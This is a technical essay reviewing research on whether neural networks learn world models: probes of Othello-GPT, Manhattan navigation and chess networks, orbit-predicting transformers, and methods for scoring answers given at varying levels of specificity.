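The networks trained on shortest paths have much worse maps. In the basic version, only 13 percent of intersections were identifiable with at least 90 percent accuracy, and a probe recovered the correct next corner for 24 percent of moves. (These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier probe's 91 percent, which was an average over positions on test routes, where busy intersections may recur.) But the network does have a representation of the destination's direction, which Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. In a city built largely as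 a grid, that direction may be most of the information an undisturbed journey requires.

The shortest-path network does its task well despite its poor map, while the random-walk network has a good map but gives roundabout directions. Beckmann and colleagues found a direction in the second network's activations that controls how straight its routes are. By adjusting it, they could shift the routes from extreme wandering towards shortest paths, so the network's usual routes are a poor measure of how direct they could be with the same map.

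Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a network that learns to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and the map reconstructed from its routes looks more like Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues found that a probe recovered the next corner 95 percent of the time from a network trained this way, compared with 82 percent from an ordinary network of the same size.

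### Seating three people

Vafa and colleagues applied the same two tests to large language models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. Each clue gives a fact such as who is in seat 1 or how far apart two people are. A state here is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. Two lists of clues that allow the same arrangements should permit the same further clues.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
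|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (70B) | 77% | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 88% | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (72B) | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

Every model's compression score is 40 percent or lower according to the study's text, but the larger Qwen model scores 53 percent in its table. The general finding still holds, since even that model failed on nearly half the states while solving 98 percent of the puzzles.

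The scoring was also all-or-nothing, since the researchers tried five further statements for each state and counted a single disagreement as failure. If the disagreements were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean agreement on about 73 percent of individual statements (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21). That is better than the raw score suggests, but still poor for a puzzle with only six possible arrangements.

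Solving a puzzle differs from passing the compression test because the solved puzzles had enough clues to leave only one arrangement, while the compression test often requires the model to keep several possibilities open. The models also wrote out their reasoning before answering, so a disagreement could come from an error in that reasoning rather than a faulty representation of the clues. These models are now years out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

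### Testing ordinary questions

Most questions to a chatbot have no list of legal continuations. *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2025) adapted the idea to questions with numerical answers, such as how many 10-foot trucks it takes to move a given number of boxes. The answer should change with the number of boxes but not with the wording of the question.

They asked five open-weight models 15 such questions. Each question had three versions with different key numbers or places, and each version had 50 phrasings. Each model answered every phrasing 50 times, so it gave 7,500 answers per question. They produced the phrasings by having GPT-4o-mini translate the question through two other languages and back into English, then check that the meaning hadn't changed.

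Write v for the number in an answer, I for the version of the question, and p for the phrasing. The total variance of the answers splits into three parts:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

The first part comes from changes in what the user wants to know, the second from changes in wording, and the third from differences between answers to the same prompt. Dividing each by the total gives shares that add up to 1. A large first share corresponds to good distinction, and a small second share to good compression.

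For the question about trucks, 81 percent of the variance in Llama 3.3 70B's answers came from the number of boxes and 2 percent from the wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 2 and 5 percent. The small model's answers varied widely even when the prompts were identical, and the standard deviation of all its answers was 58 trucks, compared with 1.6 for the large model. Larger models generally responded more to the user's purpose, but not on every question. When the models were asked how long a commute to central Boston would take, the user's purpose accounted for 18 percent of the variance in the 70B model's answers and 43 percent in Gemma 3 27B's.

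The method measures consistency but not correctness, as Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge. A model that always recommended exactly twice as many trucks as needed would get a perfect score and cost its users a lot of money. The score also depends on which versions the researchers choose. Travel from Boston to Sydney takes about as long as travel from New York to Sydney, so a model that gave nearly the same answer for both would be right, but its purpose share would be close to zero. An evaluator should first work out how much the correct answer changes between versions, and then check the model's answers against that change.

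### Looking for the worst case

The detour test replaces turns without looking for the replacements most likely to cause a mistake. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tried to find chess moves that would cause mistakes. They trained 24 small transformers on lists of moves and had each play black against an opponent that made only legal moves. The opponent won if the network replied with an illegal move or wrongly marked the game as over. This test needs no probability threshold because it uses only the network's actual reply.

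The most effective opponent looks one step ahead. For each legal move, it checks how much probability the network would give to the most likely illegal reply, then plays the move that makes this probability highest. The researchers compared it with opponents that play randomly, play the move the network ranks most likely, or play the move it ranks least likely, as in the adversarial version of the detour test.

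One network, trained on 10 million random games to predict the next token, made legal moves 99.86 percent of the time in ordinary test games. If its errors were independent, it would make an illegal move in about 7 percent of games in which it made 50 moves. An opponent that looked ahead for moves that would induce errors succeeded in 97 percent of games. Playing random moves succeeded in 67 percent, and playing the moves the network rated least likely succeeded in 52 percent, so tests with random or unlikely moves are far from the worst case. About half of the look-ahead opponent's successes came from making the network end the game too early, which is a different failure from misplacing a piece or misunderstanding how it moves.

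As in Manhattan, the failures don't seem to come mainly from a wrong map. Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that picks moves to make a board probe as inaccurate as possible. Only 14 percent of this network's illegal moves against that opponent would have been legal on the board the probe read. When they trained the network and the probe together, the probe's accuracy per square rose from 96 percent to nearly 100, but the look-ahead opponent still succeeded in 98 percent of games.

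Balogh and Jelasity infer that the board read by the probe has little causal role in most of the networks. But they probed only the last layer, and the networks might use their representation of the board in earlier layers. In the random-walk network for Manhattan, for comparison, the taxi's position was easiest to read at layer 18 of 48. Intervening at several layers would be a better test.

Networks trained on many human games looked much safer at first. The look-ahead opponent succeeded against one of them in just under 40 percent of games that began with openings from the training data. When games began with 60 random legal moves instead, it succeeded in 86 percent. This network might be acceptable on a website where people play ordinary chess, if the site checked each move for legality. It would be a bad choice for judging which moves are legal in positions that users set up themselves,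 because many of those positions would look nothing like its training games.

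## Do models keep only the detail that training rewards?

A network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello gains nothing on the current move by representing discs that don't affect which moves are legal. If networks kept only the detail that training rewards, we could tell from the training task alone what a model omits. Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on Othello and, since 2025, on planetary orbits.

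### Reading and editing an Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A move can change discs several squares away, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

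Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from the moves so far. It never received the rules or the board, and each playable square was represented only as one of 60 tokens. One version learned from 20 million synthetic games of random legal moves, and another from about 112,000 games between human players. The top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time for the version trained on synthetic games and 5.17 percent for the version trained on human games. To rule out memorisation, the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the synthetic training data. The error rate rose only to 0.02 percent.

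A linear probe that classified each square as black, white or empty mislabelled at least 20 percent of squares at every layer of the synthetic network. A small nonlinear probe mislabelled only 1.7 percent at the best layer. The same probe mislabelled about 25 percent on an untrained network, so the probe alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses this board by adjusting its activations until the probe's output showed a different colour on one square. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce.

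The linear probe had failed because it used the wrong labels. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. This suits a network that predicts both players' moves, because it can apply the same rule on every turn. But a direction in the activations that indicates black on one turn indicates white on the next, so a linear probe for "black" can't use it. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got 99.6 percent of squares right with a linear probe, compared with 75 percent for the old labels. The two sets of labels are interchangeable if you know whose turn it is, so the old probe made the network's representation of the board look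 much coarser than it was.

A score of 99.6 percent would be less impressive if most squares were easy to predict, so *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares a linear probe with a baseline that fills in the board from the list of moves and never changes a disc's colour. The probe closed 92 percent of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the activations must reflect most of the colour changes. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, so the result isn't limited to one network.

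Othello-GPT may rely less on the full board towards the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where a probe could read all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the predicted moves were correct. From about move 30, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often as the game went on. With few empty squares left, the network may be able to find the legal moves in a simpler way. But editing its internal board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, so the network hadn't stopped using it.

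### Random games and championship games

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues applied their compression and distinction tests to both versions of Othello-GPT. The synthetic version did well, but the championship version did badly on both tests. For most pairs of openings that led to the same board, it accepted different continuations. In a detour test like the one for Manhattan, the synthetic version still produced nearly perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately.

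A lack of reward in training may not explain why the championship network lacked detail, since predicting an expert's move should take more knowledge of the board than predicting a random legal one. Li and colleagues measured how much editing each square changed the probability of the predicted move. The squares that mattered in the synthetic network were mainly those that made the move legal, while many others also mattered in the championship network. Yet the nonlinear probe was wrong about at least 9.4 percent of squares in the championship network, several times the error rate for the synthetic one.

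The amount of data is a more likely explanation. The championship network had about 1/180 as many games to learn from, and experts avoid many positions that random play reaches. Training can reward a distinction without providing enough examples to learn it. The tests may also exaggerate the difference because they can't distinguish a move that the network represents as illegal from a legal move that no expert would play, as with the shortest routes through Manhattan.

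### Which inputs does a network treat alike?

These tests use the task the network trained on. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues proposed looking at how a network generalises when it learns something new. A few examples are always compatible with many rules, and a learning system's *inductive bias* is its tendency to pick some of these rules over others. Their method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests whether a network tends to pick rules that depend on the state of the world. Despite its name, it doesn't read activations. On the line of five positions, it works like this:

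1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and label each one with the label of the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune the network, which means training it further, to predict these labels.
4. Record its predictions for new sequences.
5. Repeat with 100 different sets of labels, starting each time from the original network.

A network that generalises by position will always give the same label to two sequences that end at the same position. For sequences that end at different positions, the labels should match only half the time, by chance. If m(x) is the fine-tuned network's prediction for sequence x, the two scores are

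respecting state = P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for x and x′ that lead to the same state  
distinguishing state = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) ), for x and x′ that lead to different states

The researchers rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that gives every sequence the same label respects state perfectly but doesn't distinguish between states.

They tested a transformer and four networks that instead process a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary. After the networks were trained on legal moves, each network's top prediction was always legal on the line and legal at least 99.2 percent of the time in Othello.

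| Network | Line: respecting | Line: distinguishing | Othello: respecting | Othello: distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

If the rescaling is linear, the trained transformer gave matching labels to about 74 percent of pairs that ended at the same position on the line and 66 percent of pairs that ended at different positions. That is a weak tendency to generalise by position, considering that the line has only five positions.

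The Othello scores are harder to trust, because the untrained transformer did at least as well as the trained one on both. Yet training on legal moves taught the transformer something about the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions to report whether black or white had more discs, the trained one was right 95.6 percent of the time and the untrained one 75.4 percent. All five designs did better on this task and two others about the board if they had first learned to predict moves.

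Vafa and colleagues say that networks with a better inductive bias do better on these new tasks. They report correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, but without a plus or minus sign. Recalculating these from the published scores of all ten networks, trained and untrained, gives the same sizes but negative signs, so networks with better inductive bias scores tended to do worse on the tasks. One untrained network's extreme score explains much of the 0.96. The correlations therefore don't support the claim, and a low score on the inductive bias probe is weak evidence that a network will adapt badly.

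### The right moves from the wrong board

Vafa and colleagues took networks that had learned to predict Othello moves and fine-tuned them to output the whole board instead. The Mamba networks often got some discs wrong, but the predicted board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The researchers conclude that such a network often recovers "enough of" the board to calculate the legal next moves.

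For example, suppose the last four squares of an Othello row, ending at the edge, are empty, theirs, theirs, mine. I can play on the empty square because my new disc would trap two of theirs. If a network outputs the row as empty, theirs, mine, mine, the move is still legal, though it traps only one disc. The legal moves stay the same unless the wrong disc matters along another line, but the error can change the answer to who has more discs.

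The wrong disc in the network's output is a misrepresentation, though it does no harm if the task is to name legal moves. But the fine-tuned network had to output a value for every square, so we can't tell from its output whether the original network represented the wrong colour or no colour.

The next-token coarsening groups all boards with the same legal next moves, just as it groups positions 2, 3 and 4 on the line. To test whether networks generalise by these groups, the researchers split the score for distinguishing state into one score for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves. A network that distinguished only these groups would score 0 on the pairs with the same legal moves.

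| Network | Line: same moves | Line: different moves | Othello: same moves | Othello: different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at distinguishing states that had the same legal moves, which suggests a bias towards grouping states by their legal moves. But the scores for those states were still well above 0, so the networks keep much of the detail that this grouping would discard.

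Even the bias on the line may have a simpler explanation. Positions with the same legal moves are also closer together, 1.3 steps apart on average, against 2.3 for other pairs. A network that represents position imprecisely would confuse neighbours more often and produce the same gap, without grouping positions by legal moves. A fairer test would compare pairs that are equally far apart, such as the pair 2 and 3 with the pair 1 and 2. Othello boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common than other pairs, so the same check is necessary there.

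A follow-up, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), explains why the extra detail survives. It finds that transformers learn to represent squares even when those squares have no effect on the current legal moves. Training can strengthen a feature because it improves the prediction at the current move, because it improves predictions at later moves, which can use activations computed earlier, or because the same parameters are useful elsewhere in the sequence. The paper attributes the bias towards the next-token coarsening to the first of these influences. The other two favour learning the remaining squares as well.

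Training a network to predict the next move rewards it for keeping much more detail than that move requires. We would expect this, because the network has to keep track of the board from a list of moves.

### Orbits without gravity

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits by a force between the planet and the sun,

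F = G·m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's mechanics. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, recording positions at regular intervals.

The network's predicted positions had an R² above 0.9999. Planets move so little between observations that guessing each planet stays where it is gives an R² of about 0.998, so comparing the network's error with that guess's error is more informative. The network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead and roughly 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead.

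The researchers then ran the inductive bias probe with labels calculated from the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The fine-tuned networks often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The network also predicted forces in our own solar system poorly after being fine-tuned on 1 percent of the true values.

For a larger test, they fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems. They took five samples of its predictions and used *symbolic regression*, an automated search for a formula that fits the data, on each sample. It found a different false law every time, including these two:

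F ∝ cos(cos(2.19·m₁))  
F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

Three of the five formulas didn't contain the distance. When the researchers gave a simple predictor the true state of each system, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

The results show that no single law describes the network's predictions well. They don't show that the network contains five laws of gravity, because symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions are bad enough, small differences between samples can change which formula fits best.

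The test of force strength was also harder than it looks, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit in these simulations, so the force can't be calculated from the positions alone. The researchers partly addressed this by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals their masses, and again found a false law. The test on our solar system avoids the problem because it scales the forces within each sequence.

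In a smaller experiment, the researchers gave three large language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions of a planet and ten true force values, and asked them to predict the rest. Most predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't say the values were forces, so a model might have failed to apply Newton's law even if it had learned it.

### Is the missing force an error?

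Omitting Newton's force is harmless for predicting orbits, because the ellipse and the planet's speed along it are enough to predict every later position. It is an omission rather than an error, since the original network produced no values for force. The network produced false values only after fine-tuning, and those are errors on a new task.

Vafa and colleagues want a higher standard because people use *foundation models*, networks trained once on a large dataset, for many new tasks. Newton's laws account for Kepler's ellipses and also solve problems that the ellipses don't cover. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) similarly argues that the core of a world model in astronomy is a representation that carries over to other instruments, populations and tasks. The orbit network is reliable enough for publishing tables of planetary positions but not for planning a spacecraft's course,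 because a spacecraft's path stops being an ellipse whenever its engine runs.

The main objection to the inductive bias probe is that fine-tuning may fail to draw out information that the network contains. Language models can represent the layout of a word grid but make little use of it until they are given solved examples. In Othello, fine-tuning for more than 50 steps made little difference to the transformer's scores. Increasing the number of examples from 100 to 500 had a much larger effect, raising its score for distinguishing state from 0.62 to 0.85 but lowering its score for respecting state from 0.70 to 0.58.

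The objection works against the claim that the network lacks the information. But a user with only 100 examples still gets bad predictions, whatever the activations contain. Fine-tuning is a good test of how well the model will predict for that user, while finding out what the network contains requires ordinary probes and interventions.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reason for the orbit network's failure. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, and before training, the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from the token vectors with an R² of only 0.86, which leaves a typical error of 37 percent of the coordinates' spread. Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", since calculating the force requires accurate distances.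 That may be too strong, because each token still has its own vector, so no information is lost, and the network's excellent predictions suggest that later layers can recover positions precisely.

They then trained transformers on simpler orbits, using coordinates as plain numbers and adding noise to make the networks more robust. What these networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use:

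| Past positions | R² of probes for force | R² of probes for the ellipse | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 | lower |

We can see why the shorter history favours force. If r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions and Δt is the time between observations, the next position is approximately

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a·Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the acceleration a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, bends the path towards the sun. A network given only two positions has to calculate this bend. Given 100 positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue along it, and it predicts better because noise in any one position matters less.

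Both networks were trained to predict the next position, so the training task alone didn't determine which of the two descriptions they learned. It also gave no advantage to the description that physicists consider deeper.

Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in situations unlike its training data. However, every orbit in their dataset has a sun of the same mass. Around a heavier sun, the same two positions would lead to a different third one, and a network that receives only two positions can't infer the sun's mass from them. The network that receives 100 positions at least has enough information to do so.

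## How should a correct but vague answer be scored?

Most tests of what a model knows score its answers to questions, usually against a single reference answer, without examining its activations. If the question is when Barack Obama was born and the reference is "4 August 1961", the answer "1961" gets no marks, the same as "1950". But "1961" is true, and it is precise enough for someone sorting presidents by decade of birth.

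### Credit for the right county

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed marking each answer against a list of correct answers, ordered from the most specific to the least. They call this GRANOLA QA. For the birthplace of the actor Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list. Its informativeness depends on i, the position of the most specific entry it matches:

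informativeness = exp(−λ(i − 1))

An answer that matches nothing scores 0. The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how quickly credit falls as answers get vaguer. With λ = 0.5, the town scores 1, the county 0.61 and the country 0.37. With λ = 1, the scores are 1, 0.37 and 0.14.

The choice of λ also determines when guessing a more specific answer raises the expected score. Suppose the county is certain to be Essex but the town is uncertain. With λ = 0.5, answering "Essex" scores 0.61, so naming a town scores higher on average if it has more than a 61 percent chance of being right. With λ = 1, that threshold falls to 37 percent.

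Yona and colleagues built a test of 12,452 questions by having a language model, PaLM 2, write coarser versions of known answers. They checked 124 of the questions by hand, and all the coarser answers were true. But PaLM 2 also decided how many levels each question had. Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Granuscore* that the test therefore has no fixed hierarchy, and that "England" appears at different levels in different questions. "England" is third on the list for Lewis, while "a Taiwanese record label" is second on the list for a question about a musician's label. The record label answer therefore scores higher, although nobody has shown that it is more informative. This makes averages of these scores hard to interpret across different kinds of question.

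Models often give a specific answer when they have good information only for a less specific one. Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT several times when the economist Mark Bils was born, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. The year is right, but the answers disagree on the month and day. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and has a language model state the most specific thing they have in common, here "1958". If the answers have nothing meaningful in common, DRAG outputs "I don't know".

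Marking DRAG's answers against the whole list instead of only its most specific entry raised their accuracy by nearly 20 points. For ordinary answers, the difference was about 5 points. The 20-point difference comes from the change in marking, so it isn't DRAG's gain over the model by itself. For the medium-sized PaLM 2, DRAG reduced wrong answers from 50 percent to about 36 percent and raised coarse correct answers from about 5 percent to 20 percent. It answered "I don't know" to 7 percent of questions. By subtraction, fully specific correct answers fell from about 45 percent to 37 percent.

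On these rounded figures, DRAG is an improvement only if a coarse answer is worth more than about half as much as a specific one. Yona and colleagues report that DRAG made answers more informative, but an evaluator who set λ to 1 would probably find the opposite.

They also found that for obscure people and places, DRAG's accuracy on the most specific entry fell steeply, while its accuracy on the whole list hardly fell. They conclude that models have coarse knowledge even of very rare subjects, but acknowledge that some of this may be guesswork. A model could answer "Russia" for anyone with a Russian-sounding name and often be right.

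### What should a wrong detail cost?

GRANOLA QA gives a wrong answer the same informativeness score as "I don't know", so a model never loses informativeness by guessing when it would otherwise say nothing. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, instead subtract a full point for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns credit for how much uncertainty it removes:

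credit = log(initial uncertainty / remaining uncertainty) / log(initial uncertainty / finest uncertainty)

For dates, the scoring starts with a range of 1,000 years. The correct day leaves an uncertainty of 1/365 of a year and earns 1. The correct year earns log 1,000 / log 365,000, or 0.54, and the correct century earns 0.18. These scores are based on lengths of time, so they don't depend on how many levels of precision someone listed.

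Under this rule, a model that is certain of the year should add the day only if it is more than 77 percent sure of the day, because p − (1 − p) exceeds 0.54 only when p is above 0.77. A model that can name only the century should answer only if it is at least about 85 percent sure, because a vague answer gains little even when it is correct.

Ellinger and Groh tested four recent open-weight models on when and where famous people were born and died. The table shows their results for dates, giving accuracy in percent and then the average score multiplied by 100. Any correct answer counts toward accuracy, however coarse.

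| Model | Ordinary answers | DRAG | Cut to one level | Trained to adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 13.8 / −73.5 | 9.4 / −35.8 | 87.1 / 3.4 | 56.0 / 3.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38.4 / −23.8 | 23.3 / −32.6 | 74.5 / 15.0 | 69.5 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.0 / 20.0 | 71.4 / 36.1 | 84.0 / 29.3 | 70.1 / 37.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0 / −2.6 | 62.9 / 20.0 | 83.3 / 29.9 | 62.6 / 15.5 |

DRAG made the two larger models more accurate and the two smaller ones less accurate, so the 2024 result doesn't hold for every newer model. Combining answers is a separate task, and the smallest model sometimes repeated parts of the prompt instead of doing it.

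For the column "cut to one level", the researchers removed detail from the ordinary answers, leaving only the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the others. They chose whichever level gave the best average score on the test. With its answers cut to centuries, LFM2.5 has the highest accuracy in the table, so reporting only accuracy would make the vaguest system look best. Its score, however, is barely above the 0 it would get for never answering.

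The last column shows models that Ellinger and Groh fine-tuned to choose the level. They sampled 20 answers to each training question and trained the model to give the most specific value that at least 16 of them supported. This gave the three smaller models a better score than any single level did, though the difference was tiny for LFM2.5. Gemma scored better with its dates cut to years than with this fine-tuning.

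The training rewards agreement between samples, even if they agree on something false. Gemma became more accurate on question types left out of training, but it also gave wrong answers to many questions it had previously declined. An automatic comparison favored the original model in 1,103 cases. In 916 of these, the trained model gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained.

Longer answers involve the same trade-off for each claim. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method that rewrites uncertain claims in less specific terms, which makes more of them true. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) describes a model trained to leave out its least certain details. At the strictest setting, 23.6 percent of its responses contained only verified facts, compared with none of the untrained model's. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) warns that such methods could make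 weak systems seem trustworthy "through vagueness alone", and recommends reporting both how much detail remains and how much of it the evidence supports.

### Precision and recall for image labels

Image labels often belong to a *taxonomy*, a tree of categories in which each label falls under a broader one. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, use the tree to measure separately how much of an answer is false and how much is missing. Write anc(v) for the set that contains the label v and every category above it. If p is the model's label and t the true one, then

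hierarchical precision = |anc(p) ∩ anc(t)| / |anc(p)|  
hierarchical recall = |anc(p) ∩ anc(t)| / |anc(t)|

In one of the paper's examples, the picture shows a train and the answer is "a mode of transport". Precision is 1.00 because everything in the answer is true. Recall is 0.75, which would follow if "train" were the last of four labels on its path and the answer covered the first three. For a pith helmet, the answer "neckwear" gets 0.75 for precision and 0.50 for recall, because it is partly false and leaves out more. So an omission lowers only recall, while a false label lowers precision as well.

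The researchers compared eight vision-language models, all now several generations old, on 6,000 photographs of plants, animals and other organisms. LLaVA gave the exact species name less often than any other model but came second for precision, because its answers were vague and seldom named the wrong group. GPT-4 came first for exact names and recall but third for precision, because more of its specific answers were false. The best model for a field guide may therefore not be the best for a user who mainly wants to avoid false information.

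These rankings should be treated cautiously because some of the published averages don't fit the definitions. In a second set of images, which included objects and landmarks, GPT-4 gave the exact label 78.9 percent of the time. Each of those answers should have a precision of 1, but GPT-4's published average precision is 0.168.

Scoring is difficult partly because free text is hard to place on the tree. The best automatic method agreed with a human about the exact label for only 47 percent of 416 answers. LLaVA correctly called a gray petaltail a "dragonfly", but the method placed this answer under "skimmers", a family of dragonflies that doesn't include petaltails. It thus replaced a correct but vague answer with a more specific one that was wrong.

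### The wrong castle and the right mushroom

In another example from Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, the picture shows Stirling Castle in Scotland, but the model answers with the Château de Ranrouët in France. Precision and recall are both 0.83, which is consistent with two six-label paths that differ only in the last label. A visitor who asked which castle this was would still consider the answer wrong.

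The answer "a castle" would have a precision of 1.00 and the same recall of 0.83. Researchers often combine the two measures in an *F1 score*, their harmonic mean, which is 0.91 for "a castle" and 0.83 for the wrong castle. Naming the wrong castle lowers the score so little that a model would increase its average F1 by naming one whenever it was more than 45 percent sure. The score also depends on how many categories somebody has put above "castle". With six more, the wrong castle would score 0.92.

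A taxonomy can also group things in a way that doesn't suit the task. Suppose someone photographs a death cap, a deadly mushroom, and asks an app to identify it before deciding whether to eat it. The simplified taxonomy in this table has five levels: fungus, gilled mushroom, family, genus and species.

| Answer | Precision | Recall | What the answer implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 1.00 | 1.00 | Don't eat it |
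| Gilled mushroom | 1.00 | 0.40 | Could be either |
| Destroying angel (deadly) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Don't eat it |
| Caesar's mushroom (edible) | 0.80 | 0.80 | Safe to eat |
| Field mushroom (edible) | 0.40 | 0.40 | Safe to eat |

"Gilled mushroom" is true but useless, since field mushrooms have gills too. The two answers that score 0.80 are equally close to the truth in the taxonomy because all three species belong to the genus *Amanita*, but one answer keeps the user safe and the other could kill them.

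Setting a *required level* of detail settles how to score the castle example. If the task is to identify the individual castle, "a castle" is true but incomplete, and "the Château de Ranrouët" is wrong and gets no credit for being a castle. A required level also allows errors in unnecessary detail to be ignored. When Ellinger and Groh cut Ministral's dates to the year, its accuracy rose from 38 to 75 percent on the same answers. The 75 percent figure is the relevant one for someone who needs only the year, because wrong days and months don't matter to them.

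For the mushroom, no level above the species is specific enough, because even the genus includes both deadly and edible species. Requiring the exact species would be safe, but it would reject the answer "destroying angel", which leads to the right decision. The task needs a *required grouping*, with deadly species in one group and edible ones in another. An answer is specific enough if every species it leaves open belongs to the same group. This applies the earlier rule for adequate groupings to answers instead of activations.

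The evaluator should still record that "destroying angel" is false. That answer is adequate for deciding what to eat, but it would put a false entry in a survey of local fungi. The evaluator should also choose the level or grouping before seeing any of the model's answers, since it would otherwise be easy to pick one that raises its score.

### Partial credit and lucky guesses

*Bio-VQA*, a set of 1.86 million questions about biological images, combines partial credit with a correction for guessing. Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, used it to test 18 open-weight models with about 4 to 38 billion parameters. To give partial credit for species identification, they use a measure called Wu–Palmer similarity:

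similarity = 2 × depth of the deepest shared category / (depth of the answer + depth of the true label)

If the correct family for a bird is the New World warblers and the model answers "thrushes", the two families share a kingdom, phylum, class and order. Counting the kingdom as depth 1, their similarity is 2 × 4 / (5 + 5) = 0.8. The answer "fungi" gets 0. This is better than treating both mistakes alike, but for a single image the formula equals F1 for hierarchical precision and recall, so it also gives the wrong castle 0.83.

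The correction for guessing matters most for coarse questions. Half the images in the main identification test show chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates, so a program that always answered "Chordata" would be right 50 percent of the time. Rayeed and colleagues call the score of such a program the *floor*. The last column here shows what share of the gap between the floor and a perfect score the models closed on average, calculated as (accuracy − floor) / (1 − floor).

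| Question | Average accuracy | Floor | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 72.5% | 50.0% | 45% |
| Class | 54.5% | 10.0% | 49% |
| Family | 38.2% | 6.0% | 34% |
| Genus | 24.7% | 3.5% | 22% |
| Scientific name | 12.3% | 0.1% | 12% |

Before the correction, the models seem much better at phylum than at class, but after it they are slightly better at class. With or without the correction, accuracy falls steadily from class to the finer levels.

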